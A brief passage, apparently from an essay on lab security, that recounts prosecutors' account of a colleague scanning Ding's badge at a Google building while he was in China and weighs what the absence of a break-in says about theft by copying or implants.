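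According to prosecutors, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be working in the United States while he was in China. The absence of a known break-in is some evidence against crude robberies, which would leave broken doors and missing machines, but much weaker evidence against copying or implants.
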